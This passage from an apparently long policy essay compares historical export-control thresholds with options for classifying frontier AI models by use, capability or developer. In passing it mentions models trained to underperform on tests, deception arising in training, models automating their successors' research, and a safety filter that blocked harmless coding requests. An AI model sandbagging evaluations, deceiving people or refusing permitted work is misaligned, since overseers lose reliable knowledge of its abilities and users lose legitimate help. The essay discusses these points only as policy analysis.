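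The threshold then rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. The figures below for 1996 to 1999 applied to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, and military buyers faced lower thresholds.

| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1992 figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 1 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 36 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 63 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
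| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

By 2004 a new desktop computer typically ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed at which a computer needed a licence in 1992.

Officials chose the later thresholds mainly by forecasting what manufacturers would soon sell. In August 2000 they expected machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. By law, the president also had to tell Congress about every potential military use of computers at the new level. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the president's report covered 22 uses, although a study for the government had identified 172.

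The forecasts weren't always right either. To justify the 2002 increase, officials predicted that servers of about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available early that year and named ten companies as suppliers. Auditors contacted all ten for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one was making such a server. Officials had taken the prediction from the computer industry, which wanted the threshold raised.

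Buyers could also get round the control by linking computers together. The limit applied to single machines, but by 2000 engineers had built clusters from ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold. However, officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO auditors that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 found that they did not match a stand-alone supercomputer. GAO's conclusion that the whole system was ineffective may therefore be too strong.

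The unit itself lasted until 2006. A Stanford study had called it a poor benchmark in 1995, and President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the computer controls, but a 1998 act of Congress required him to keep them. BIS explained in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that the old formula overstated some computers' scientific ability by as much as a factor of two, because it counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap multimedia chips do in bulk.

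The new formula counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for other processors. Vector processors apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were suited to important security work. BIS set the threshold at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector computer reached it at 0.83 trillion actual operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.9), and any other computer at 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3).

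This was a better measure for nuclear simulation but a worse one for AI, so today's chip thresholds include short-number calculations again. The right measure of computing power therefore depends on which use officials are worried about.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, and the simplest attack is to try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Key length works well as a legal measure because a company chooses it before building the product and anyone can check it.

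In the early 1990s, the US usually limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit encryption keys, because officials wanted intelligence agencies to be able to break the encryption. The government treated stronger encryption as a munition. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, spent three years under investigation for exporting it without a licence (Bratus, Capelis et al., 2014).

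The government relaxed the limits in steps. In December 1996, according to the Federal Register's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996), it allowed companies to export 56-bit products if they committed to building or marketing "recoverable" encryption, which lets a third party obtain the key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation showed how weak 56-bit encryption had become by finding a key in under three days with a machine it had built for less than $250,000.

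The next step was a rule of December 1998, described in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). It freed 56-bit products for all users and allowed keys of 128 bits or more for banks, health organisations and online merchants in certain countries, so the threshold now depended partly on the customer. In January 2000 officials let companies export products of any key length to non-government users after a technical review (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy*, 2000). A further update that October followed similar changes in the EU, and its stated purpose was to keep US companies competitive (Federal Register, 2000).

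Even then, the reporting rules depended partly on key length. Exporters had to report most commercial sales twice a year, but not sales of products with keys of 64 bits or less, according to WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*.

### How long a threshold lasts

Computers and encryption both outgrew fixed numbers, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long such a number can last. Suppose officials set a threshold some way above the present level of a technology, and the technology improves by the same factor every year:

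years until passed = log(margin) ÷ log(yearly growth)

If computer performance doubles every 18 months, it grows about 1.59-fold a year. At that rate, ordinary machines pass a threshold set at ten times their current performance in about five years (log(10) ÷ log(1.59)). In Epoch AI's main scenario, the training compute of the largest AI models grows 4.6-fold a year.

| Margin | Doubling every 18 months | Growing 4.6-fold a year |
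|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 times | 10.0 years | 3.0 years |

The AI column is for the largest training run, so developers with less money would pass the threshold later. Even so, a margin that gave officials five years with computers would give them about 18 months with AI.

In both historical cases, officials relaxed the threshold sooner than faster chips alone would suggest. Doubling every 18 months would have raised computer performance about a hundredfold between 1992 and 2002, but officials raised the threshold for computers about a thousandfold, partly because manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine and partly because the industry lobbied for increases. For encryption, the same rate of doubling would have taken 24 years (16 × 1.5) to make a 56-bit key as easy to break as a 40-bit key had been. The government gave up the 56-bit limit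 about three years after adopting it, largely because online commerce needed stronger keys and foreign companies could supply them.

Unlike these export limits, which lose their purpose once the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere, a training-compute threshold that requires testing for dangerous abilities still has a purpose when many models exceed it. The hundredth model above 10^26 operations may be as dangerous as the first. Having many models above the threshold makes the rule expensive to administer, but it isn't evidence that the models are safe.

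Raising the threshold also has a different effect for AI than for computers. A computer rated at 195 MTOPS was no faster in 2002 than in 1992, but the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year as algorithms improve. If officials raised an AI threshold in step with the largest training runs, the rule would stop covering some models that were more capable than the ones it originally covered.

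Mistakes with hardware could sometimes be reversed, too, and McLoughlin and Fergusson report two cases. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese weapons research institute, and it was back in the United States by the end of the year. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and after two years of negotiation agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can easily make more copies, so returning one wouldn't undo the transfer.

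### Missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary agreement that began in 1987 and now has 35 member countries. Its strictest class, Category I, covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The drafters had nuclear weapons in mind, and 500 kg was roughly the weight of a simple warhead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, governments should have "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, whatever their purpose. The regime's handbook, MTCR (2017), puts rockets and unmanned aircraft that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload in Category II, where governments have more discretion.

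These numbers have stayed the same for decades, unlike the computer thresholds, partly because the distance to a neighbouring capital doesn't change and a half-tonne warhead is as destructive now as it was in 1987. The MTCR limits also apply directly to the dangerous ability, delivering a heavy weapon over a long distance, rather than to a proxy for it.

Drones caused difficulty because they fitted the MTCR's numbers but not its purpose. A large surveillance drone such as the American Reaper can exceed both figures, so the MTCR treats it like a cruise missile even though it is designed to return. A crewed fighter jet can carry far more over a longer distance, but it is exempt because it has a pilot. Horowitz (2017) argued that drones belonged in the same exempt category as crewed aircraft, and that a regime which claimed to control drones but clearly failed to would also lose credibility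 on missiles.

Changing the MTCR's list requires consensus, so the United States changed its interpretation of the list. In July 2020 it announced that it would no longer apply the strict Category I restriction to drones that fly slower than 800 km per hour, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. The change applied to the Reaper and the Predator but not to fast cruise missiles. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began treating drones like fighter jets, which China Daily (2025) reported would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

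Commercial rivalry mattered here, as it had with encryption. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* cites an American official who did not want to cede the market to Turkey and China. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes beyond reinterpreting the rules. It argues that selling American missiles to chosen countries is now part of the solution, and that the presumption of denial should be dropped.

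### Building to just below the line

A Russian missile maker designed a product to fit just under an export threshold before Nvidia did. Russia's state arms exporter, Rosoboronexport, advertises the Iskander-E missile in *ISKANDER-E Tactical Ballistic Missile System* with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, both just under the MTCR limits. CSIS's *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)* gives the version in Russian service a range of 400 to 500 km. Army Technology describes the export version as designed to meet the MTCR's guidelines.

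Computer buyers could similarly use upgrades to exceed a performance limit. *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, part of a congressional investigation of technology transfers to China, cites a Defense Department warning that a customer could notify the Commerce Department of a machine within the 7,000 MTOPS limit, then add processors of less than 2,000 MTOPS each, which nobody had to report.

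Such designs do not always defeat a rule. A country that buys the Iskander-E gets a weapon with a much shorter range than the Russian army's, which is what the MTCR was meant to achieve. A training-compute threshold gives less protection against such designs. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations stays below the 10^26 threshold but gives up only 1% of its computing, and its model would be almost as capable as one trained just above the threshold.

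A missile that carries 700 kg for 280 km might carry 500 kg for more than 300 km, so a seller could choose the figures that kept it out of the MTCR's Category I. Governments therefore have to consider the trade-off between range and payload, as the South African government's version of the MTCR list requires. AI developers can similarly trade computing used in training for computing used when the model runs. Engineers can calculate how far a missile will fly with a lighter load, but no equally reliable calculation exists for AI.

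It would also be harder to build a model to just below a capability threshold than a missile to just below 300 km. Missile designers know the range they are aiming for, whereas AI developers may not know what a model can do even after testing it. Users can also raise a model's ability after release by connecting it to better software, while a foreign army can't easily add 200 km to the range of an Iskander-E. However, a developer can train a model to do badly on a test more easily than a missile maker can hide a missile's range.

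### "Intrusion software"

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agrees on common export lists, tried to control tools for breaking into computers. According to Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018), Britain and France had proposed the new entries after the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. The drafters defined the tools by what they do, because no number could describe them.

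"Intrusion software" had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to do at least one of two things:

- extract data from the device, or modify data on it
- change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

The drafters put on the control list the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* defended this design because it targeted the systems that create and direct spyware and left alone the malicious code that researchers need to exchange.

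Security researchers thought the definition covered much ordinary software. Bratus and colleagues thought the drafters had confused a technique with one of its uses, since changing a program's normal path is also standard in antivirus products, remote management and operating systems. Microsoft's Detours library, which programmers use to repair and monitor software as it runs, fitted the definition both as intrusion software and as a tool for making it. BlackICE, an early personal firewall that installed itself by altering the way Windows ran, also fitted the definition. The list of exceptions covered debuggers and a few other kinds of tool, but not these.

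They proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, which sends data out of a computer without informed permission. This definition targets the harm more directly, since spyware is of little use if it can't send back the data it collects. But it would have left a different gap, because it doesn't cover software that only damages a computer.

The US government proposed its own version of the controls in 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the complaints into three: the entries covered too much, they would require licences for legitimate security work, and the control on development technology could cripple research. The Commerce Department dropped the proposal. American negotiators failed to get the wording changed in 2016 but had more success in 2017.

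| | 2013 wording | 2017 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled products | Those made to operate or communicate with intrusion software | Those made for "command and control" of it |
| Sharing flaws and responding to attacks | No exemption | Exempt from the technology controls |
| Software updates | No exemption | Exempt if the product only provides basic updates |

Hinck notes that the exemptions may not protect a legitimate security product that alters other programs but isn't used to report flaws or respond to attacks. BIS tried to solve that problem in its own rule, published in October 2021, eight years after the original agreement. The rule lets exporters send most of these tools to most countries without a licence. The main exceptions are sales to certain government customers, sales to some private customers in countries such as China, and any sale where the exporter has reason to know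 that somebody will use the tool to interfere with a computer without its owner's permission. The definition still describes a technical function, but whether an exporter needs a licence depends largely on the customer and the intended use.

### When a rule catches defenders

The encryption and intrusion controls both restricted people trying to protect computers. Banks needed the same strong keys that worried intelligence agencies, and researchers who find a flaw often have to write code that exploits it to prove the flaw is real. The Internet Governance Project reported that VUPEN, a company that traded in such exploits, announced that it would not sell to some countries. That was close to what the drafters wanted. But the same report quotes Katie Moussouris, then at the security company HackerOne, who warned that the definition in the intrusion controls included the basic components of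 all vulnerability research.

In both cases governments kept some controls but exempted defenders. They first exempted certain customers, such as banks in 1998, and later certain activities, such as reporting flaws in 2017. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, compared the intrusion controls with the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Approved organisations were also the first to regain access to those models.

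Exempting defenders is harder with AI models in one respect. A company that exports a hacking tool knows what the tool is for, but the same general-purpose model can repair a flaw for one user and exploit it for the next, so an exemption for the model would cover both users. A developer that publishes the model's weights can't enforce any exemption.

If the model stays on the developer's servers, though, exemptions should work better than they did for exported software. The developer can check who a customer is, watch for misuse and withdraw access the same day. A company that sold a surveillance system to a foreign police force in 2012 could do little after delivery. Filters still hinder defenders. Fable 5's new filter, for example, blocked harmless coding requests.

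### Pathogens

US rules on dangerous biology started with a list of named "select agents", several dozen viruses, bacteria and toxins such as Ebola virus and ricin. A laboratory must register before it holds one. Scientists can easily tell whether the rule applies, because they only have to know which agent they have. But officials can't list a danger before somebody recognises it. They added the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in 2005, the year researchers published its reconstruction, and certain laboratory hybrids of the two SARS viruses in late 2021, well into the COVID-19 pandemic.

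In 2011 two research teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and the US government responded the next year with a policy whose coverage also depended on what an experiment might produce. It covered a project only if the work involved one of 15 named agents and could be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a disease to spread. Dangerous work on an unlisted organism was therefore not covered. In 2018 Canadian scientists described in a paper how they had assembled horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Critics feared that others could use the method to recreate smallpox, a close relative. Horsepox was not one of the 15 agents, so the US policy would not have covered the same work in an American laboratory.

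A 2017 framework for health research, by contrast, named no agents. It applied to projects "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. Scientists and funders had to decide what they could reasonably anticipate, and in 2023 GAO criticized the government for giving them no standard for doing so. A broader 2024 policy combined the two approaches. It used a longer list of agents and effects for one category of research and a purely functional test for another. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. His order defines dangerous research by seven outcomes and names no pathogens.

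### Lists and functional tests

The pathogen rules originally named particular organisms and missed dangerous work on others. By 2024 they had added functional tests to the list. The intrusion rule originally described a function and covered too much ordinary software, and by 2021 it had added exemptions and specific classes of customer. The two cases suggest that a list is easier to follow, that a functional test goes out of date less easily, and that officials who begin with one tend to borrow from the other.

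A list of named AI models would go out of date much faster than a list of viruses. Smallpox has been the same disease for centuries, but Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. A developer could avoid such a list by releasing a new version.

Functional tests are hard to apply to AI for a different reason, because they usually depend on someone's purpose or plan. A biologist applying for funding to study how a virus spreads has to describe the experiment, so a reviewer can ask beforehand what it might produce. But a company training a general-purpose model is trying to make it better at nearly everything, and a dangerous ability may appear that nobody planned or noticed before release.

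The phrase "specially designed" creates the same difficulty in export law. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, considers it hard to apply to AI models with many uses. The example company's model can write code that exploits security flaws, but the 2013 intrusion controls probably wouldn't cover it because it wasn't specially designed for that. They could still cover a much weaker program that did nothing else. SIPRI adds that controlling all widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

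AI should be easier to classify than pathogens in one respect, because it is easier to test. Scientists can't safely make an altered virus and let it spread to find out whether it would cause a pandemic, so they have to rely on prediction. A developer can give a finished model thousands of dangerous tasks on an isolated network before anyone else has access to it, though this only works if the network stays isolated.

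## Should capability be the main basis of classification?

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first bill on frontier models. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, described the key issue as whether to regulate models by the cost and computation needed to develop them or to evaluate "the system's actual risks". Commentators have since argued for basing the heaviest duties on how people use AI, on what a model can do, or on who develops it. Most accept that the other two bases have some role.

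### The case for use

Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Only the second complaint supports classification by use. The first is an argument against using training compute as a proxy for capability, and someone who wanted to test every model for dangerous abilities could also make it. Newsom did not object to rules for developers in principle, and a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold.

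Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a more general argument in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter. They argue that whether an answer is safe usually depends on information the model doesn't have. The text of a phishing email, for example, can be an ordinary request to finish a project before a deadline. The harmful part is the linked web page, which isn't part of the model's input. A developer could reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Similarly, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be general ones about biology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as software that scans incoming email, to be placed where attacks happen. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

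A rule based on use, however, comes too late for harm that begins before the model is used. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that a thief could steal the weights during development. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a tendency to deceive people would probably arise in training, and that users could do little to detect or correct it. Enforcement is another difficulty. thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected that there is no way to enforce use limits on users, "let alone on the systems themselves".

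Supporters of the use-based position can reply that restrictions on developers won't work for long either. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient. That is a good reason to improve email filters and hospital security, but it doesn't show that developers should have no duties in the meantime. The paper itself favours a "broad portfolio of defenses" that includes work on the models.

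The argument that safety is not a property of a model is also a weaker objection to capability categories than it first appears. Evaluators can test whether a model can break into a well-protected computer, even though whether a particular email is harmful depends on context. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such testing as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements don't help anyone decide where a safeguard should go.

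Rules based on use can also burden more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that under the Texas bill HB 1709, even advertising a job on social media might have required an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm helped decide who saw the advertisement. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) prefers to apply existing laws within each industry. This avoids new paperwork, but a bank regulator, for example, has no particular reason to test a model on virology.

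### The case for capability

The argument for classifying AI by capability starts with dangers common to every sector. A model that can break into computers can do so whether the customer is a bank, a school or a criminal. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, argues that frontier laws should cover the few models whose capabilities create exceptional risks. Other laws would deal with discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data based on how people use a system. This division answers an objection in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which says capability criteria work poorly for risks that a model's performance alone doesn't reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights.

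Most frontier laws don't test capability, though. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises US policy for defining the frontier by inputs such as training compute and chip performance instead of effects in real operations. Maldonado objects that fixed figures go out of date. When the Biden administration adopted the figure of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025.

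Under several recent proposals, the definition would change as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition that covers only models and requires a frontier model to outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Suppose the best score on a general test was 60 a year ago and is 80 today. A new model that scores 65 is a frontier model under the one-year rule, but one that scores 55 is not.

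Maldonado wants Congress to make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, responsible for writing a definition based on the relevant dangers and updating it regularly. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) also wants the federal government to set the definition, because developers release frontier models across state and national borders.

A moving definition can stop covering a model that is still dangerous. A model that could help somebody make a virus in 2026 could still do so in 2028, when it might be too far behind to count as a frontier model. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a summary of a series of expert workshops, Toner and Fist distinguish models at the moving edge of the field from models above a fixed level of risk. They consider the moving edge more feasible for frontier regulation. They think the immediate purpose of such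 regulation should be to show the government what new models can do. A moving definition works for duties to test and report, but less well for safeguards, which should last as long as the danger does.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that shifting baselines can have a related "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk keeps rising without anyone noticing.

Another proposal, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), borrows from bank regulation. Requirements would tighten when capabilities across the leading companies were advancing quickly and relax when progress slowed. Developers would find it harder to time releases around a moving threshold than a fixed one, but also harder to plan for compliance.

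Ball and Ramakrishnan have a more basic objection to direct capability tests. Experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and one purpose of regulation is to find out. If a law applied only after a developer found a dangerous property, the developer would have a reason not to look. Having CAISI do the testing, as Maldonado proposes, would weaken that incentive if CAISI could examine the model before release, but CAISI would still have to settle the disputes about measurement.

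### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead start with the company. They compare AI with banking and medicines. Drug makers don't usually do anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it ships, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. A developer that runs and updates its models for customers is more like a bank. The bank comparison is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer has about as much control over published weights as a drug company has over pills it has already sold.

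This approach also avoids having to decide when an update has produced a new model. A large developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it found in anything it was training, storing or running, and also between those dates if it made a decision likely to increase capabilities substantially. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, so legislators would have to revise the threshold less often.

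Bommasani and colleagues warned California about thresholds based on a developer's size, citing DeepSeek, a small company that built a highly influential model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by measures such as number of employees, while a huge company in another industry might be covered because it was trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold of $1 billion counts only spending on advanced AI research, so it would leave out the huge company but would also miss a low-cost developer.

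They concede that entity-based regulation might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, and that they have no "very good answer" for that situation. But they argue that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks, and that a high threshold spares startups. They are less worried that a company would split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are few frontier developers to watch.

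Their definition still relies partly on capability. Spending counts only if the research aims at models that can "perform a wide range of intellectual tasks" and roughly match a typical person at adapting or reasoning. A regulator would therefore have to judge what sort of model a company was trying to build.

### Four hard cases

The table compares a rule for AI used in sensitive decisions such as hiring, a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, a direct test of hacking ability, and a threshold of $1 billion in AI research spending by the developer.

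| Case | Use | Compute | Tested capability | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model distilled from a large one | Covered only in a listed use | Missed | Covered if somebody tests it | Covered only if a large developer made it |
| Powerful model used only inside its developer | Missed unless the internal use is listed | Covered if duties start before release | Covered if testers have access | Covered if the developer is large |
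| Ordinary model made dangerous by its tools | Covered only in a listed use | Missed | Covered if the test includes the tools | Covered only if a large developer is responsible |
| Downloaded model that someone else modifies | Covered once in a listed use | The change is usually too small to count | Covered if somebody tests it again | Usually covers only the original developer |

**Distillation.** The best distilled models can match others with 60% less training compute, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). At that rate, an ability that normally takes 2 × 10^26 operations would take 8 × 10^25, which is below the US states' threshold. The example company's distilled model, at 5 × 10^24, is far below the threshold. A hacking test would catch that model, but many harmless small models would have to be tested too.

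Lawmakers could instead cover a model because of the model it was distilled from. Maldonado notes that New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models until the March 2026 amendments removed the provision. Such a rule needs no capability test, but without further conditions it would also cover a small model distilled only to sort customer emails. The developer threshold covers the example company's small model because the company spends $3 billion a year, but it would not cover a startup that made an equally capable copy by sending the large model millions of questions.

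**Internal use.** Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to make money on financial markets. A use-based rule could cover trading, but legislators would have to foresee each internal use, including building the model's successor. Lorica thinks requiring an evaluation before a model does that work is more practical than banning self-improving AI, which is hard to define. But he asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model had passed.

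The developer threshold handles this case best, because a duty to report doesn't depend on a sale or on any one model. It can also cover dangerous combinations of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a capable autonomous model without dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has such data. Each might pass when tested separately, although the two could be dangerous together. The drawback is that inspectors would need to see a company's most valuable secrets, but this would affect only a few companies.

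Programs such as OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw connect a model to a computer and let it carry out tasks. Sexton points out that rules for models don't cover these systems, which have risks of their own. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes agents and groups of agents in its definition of frontier AI, and accepts that the boundary changes with their tools and permissions. This approach is the most accurate but requires the most testing. Twenty models and twenty agent programs make 400 pairs to test, and an update to either the model or the program could change the result. The developer threshold requires less testing, but if volunteers write the program and a small company supplies the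 model, it covers neither. A use-based rule works well for a bank that lets an agent approve loans, but does little about an attacker, who won't register the use.

**Modified downloads.** Fine-tuning the example model would typically take under 2 × 10^24 operations. Someone who downloaded it and cheaply removed its safeguards would be far below both the EU's one-third threshold for modifications and SB 1047's $10 million condition. If the law classified the original model without regard to its safeguards, the developer would have had duties before releasing it.

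*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) suggests regulating developers or whole "model families", because separate requirements for nearly identical models may be redundant. A family rule would cover the modified copy without a new test, but it would also cover a hospital's version for writing up notes. It would be just as hard to enforce against someone who modifies a model anonymously. Bommasani and colleagues propose that websites hosting models publish download figures, which would at least show how widely a model had spread. Once a criminal has a modified copy, the main remaining defences are those that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend at the point of attack.

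### Combined designs

Since each basis misses something, many laws and proposals combine them. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as a possible intermediate step, that a law could apply to any developer that had trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations. The law would then cover all of that developer's risky activities, not just those involving that model.

California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December 2026, uses both spending and compute thresholds. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and trained at least one model above 10^25 operations. The bill would limit the share of its computing that such a developer could devote to frontier research. It would also make the developer wait a set period after last changing a model's weights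 before using the model to automate that research. Both limits cover internal use, which a rule triggered by a sale would miss. Lifland and colleagues support the bill because they want to slow AI development, and they advised one of its sponsoring organisations.

The spending condition makes the low compute threshold less of a problem. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, attacked a draft federal bill written by Anthropic because it classified models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. He argued that the bill would eventually cover many startups. Under SB 27, a startup could exceed 10^25 and stay outside the law as long as it spent less than $1 billion. But the spending condition also exempts a developer who builds a dangerous model at low cost. If SB 27 joined its two conditions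 with "or", it would cover that developer, but also the startups Sacks wanted to protect.

Toner and Fist describe two ways to manage this trade-off. A law can start with a narrow definition and use extra criteria to bring in more models, which leaves the regulator to find dangerous models outside the definition. Or it can start with a broad definition and let companies show that they should be exempt, which puts the work on companies, many of them harmless. The EU AI Act does some of both, since providers can contest the systemic-risk label and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

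A better way to combine the bases is to attach different duties to each one. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that fits the rule's purpose, and note that regulators can't apply every threshold at the same stage. They can't measure a model's effect on society until people are using it, so a rule about training data would be of little use if it applied only to models that later became popular.

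Under this approach, the example company would have to protect its weights and report on its research from the start because of how much it spends. Both the CV screener and the coding assistant would then need safeguards against misuse because the model can hack. An employer using the CV screener would have to check it for discrimination. Capability would be the main basis for the safeguards, but not for the reporting duties or the hiring rules. This fits the evidence from the hard cases better than using one basis for everything.

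People would still dispute the boundaries of such a law. The company's accountants would have to decide which salaries count as frontier research, and the employer would need technical information that only the developer has. Regulators would have to check what companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing compute rules rely on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to verify them. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it applies.

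Small developers also remain a problem. If a startup distils a model that is good at hacking, it spends too little to fall under the reporting duties, and it may never run the test that would require safeguards.
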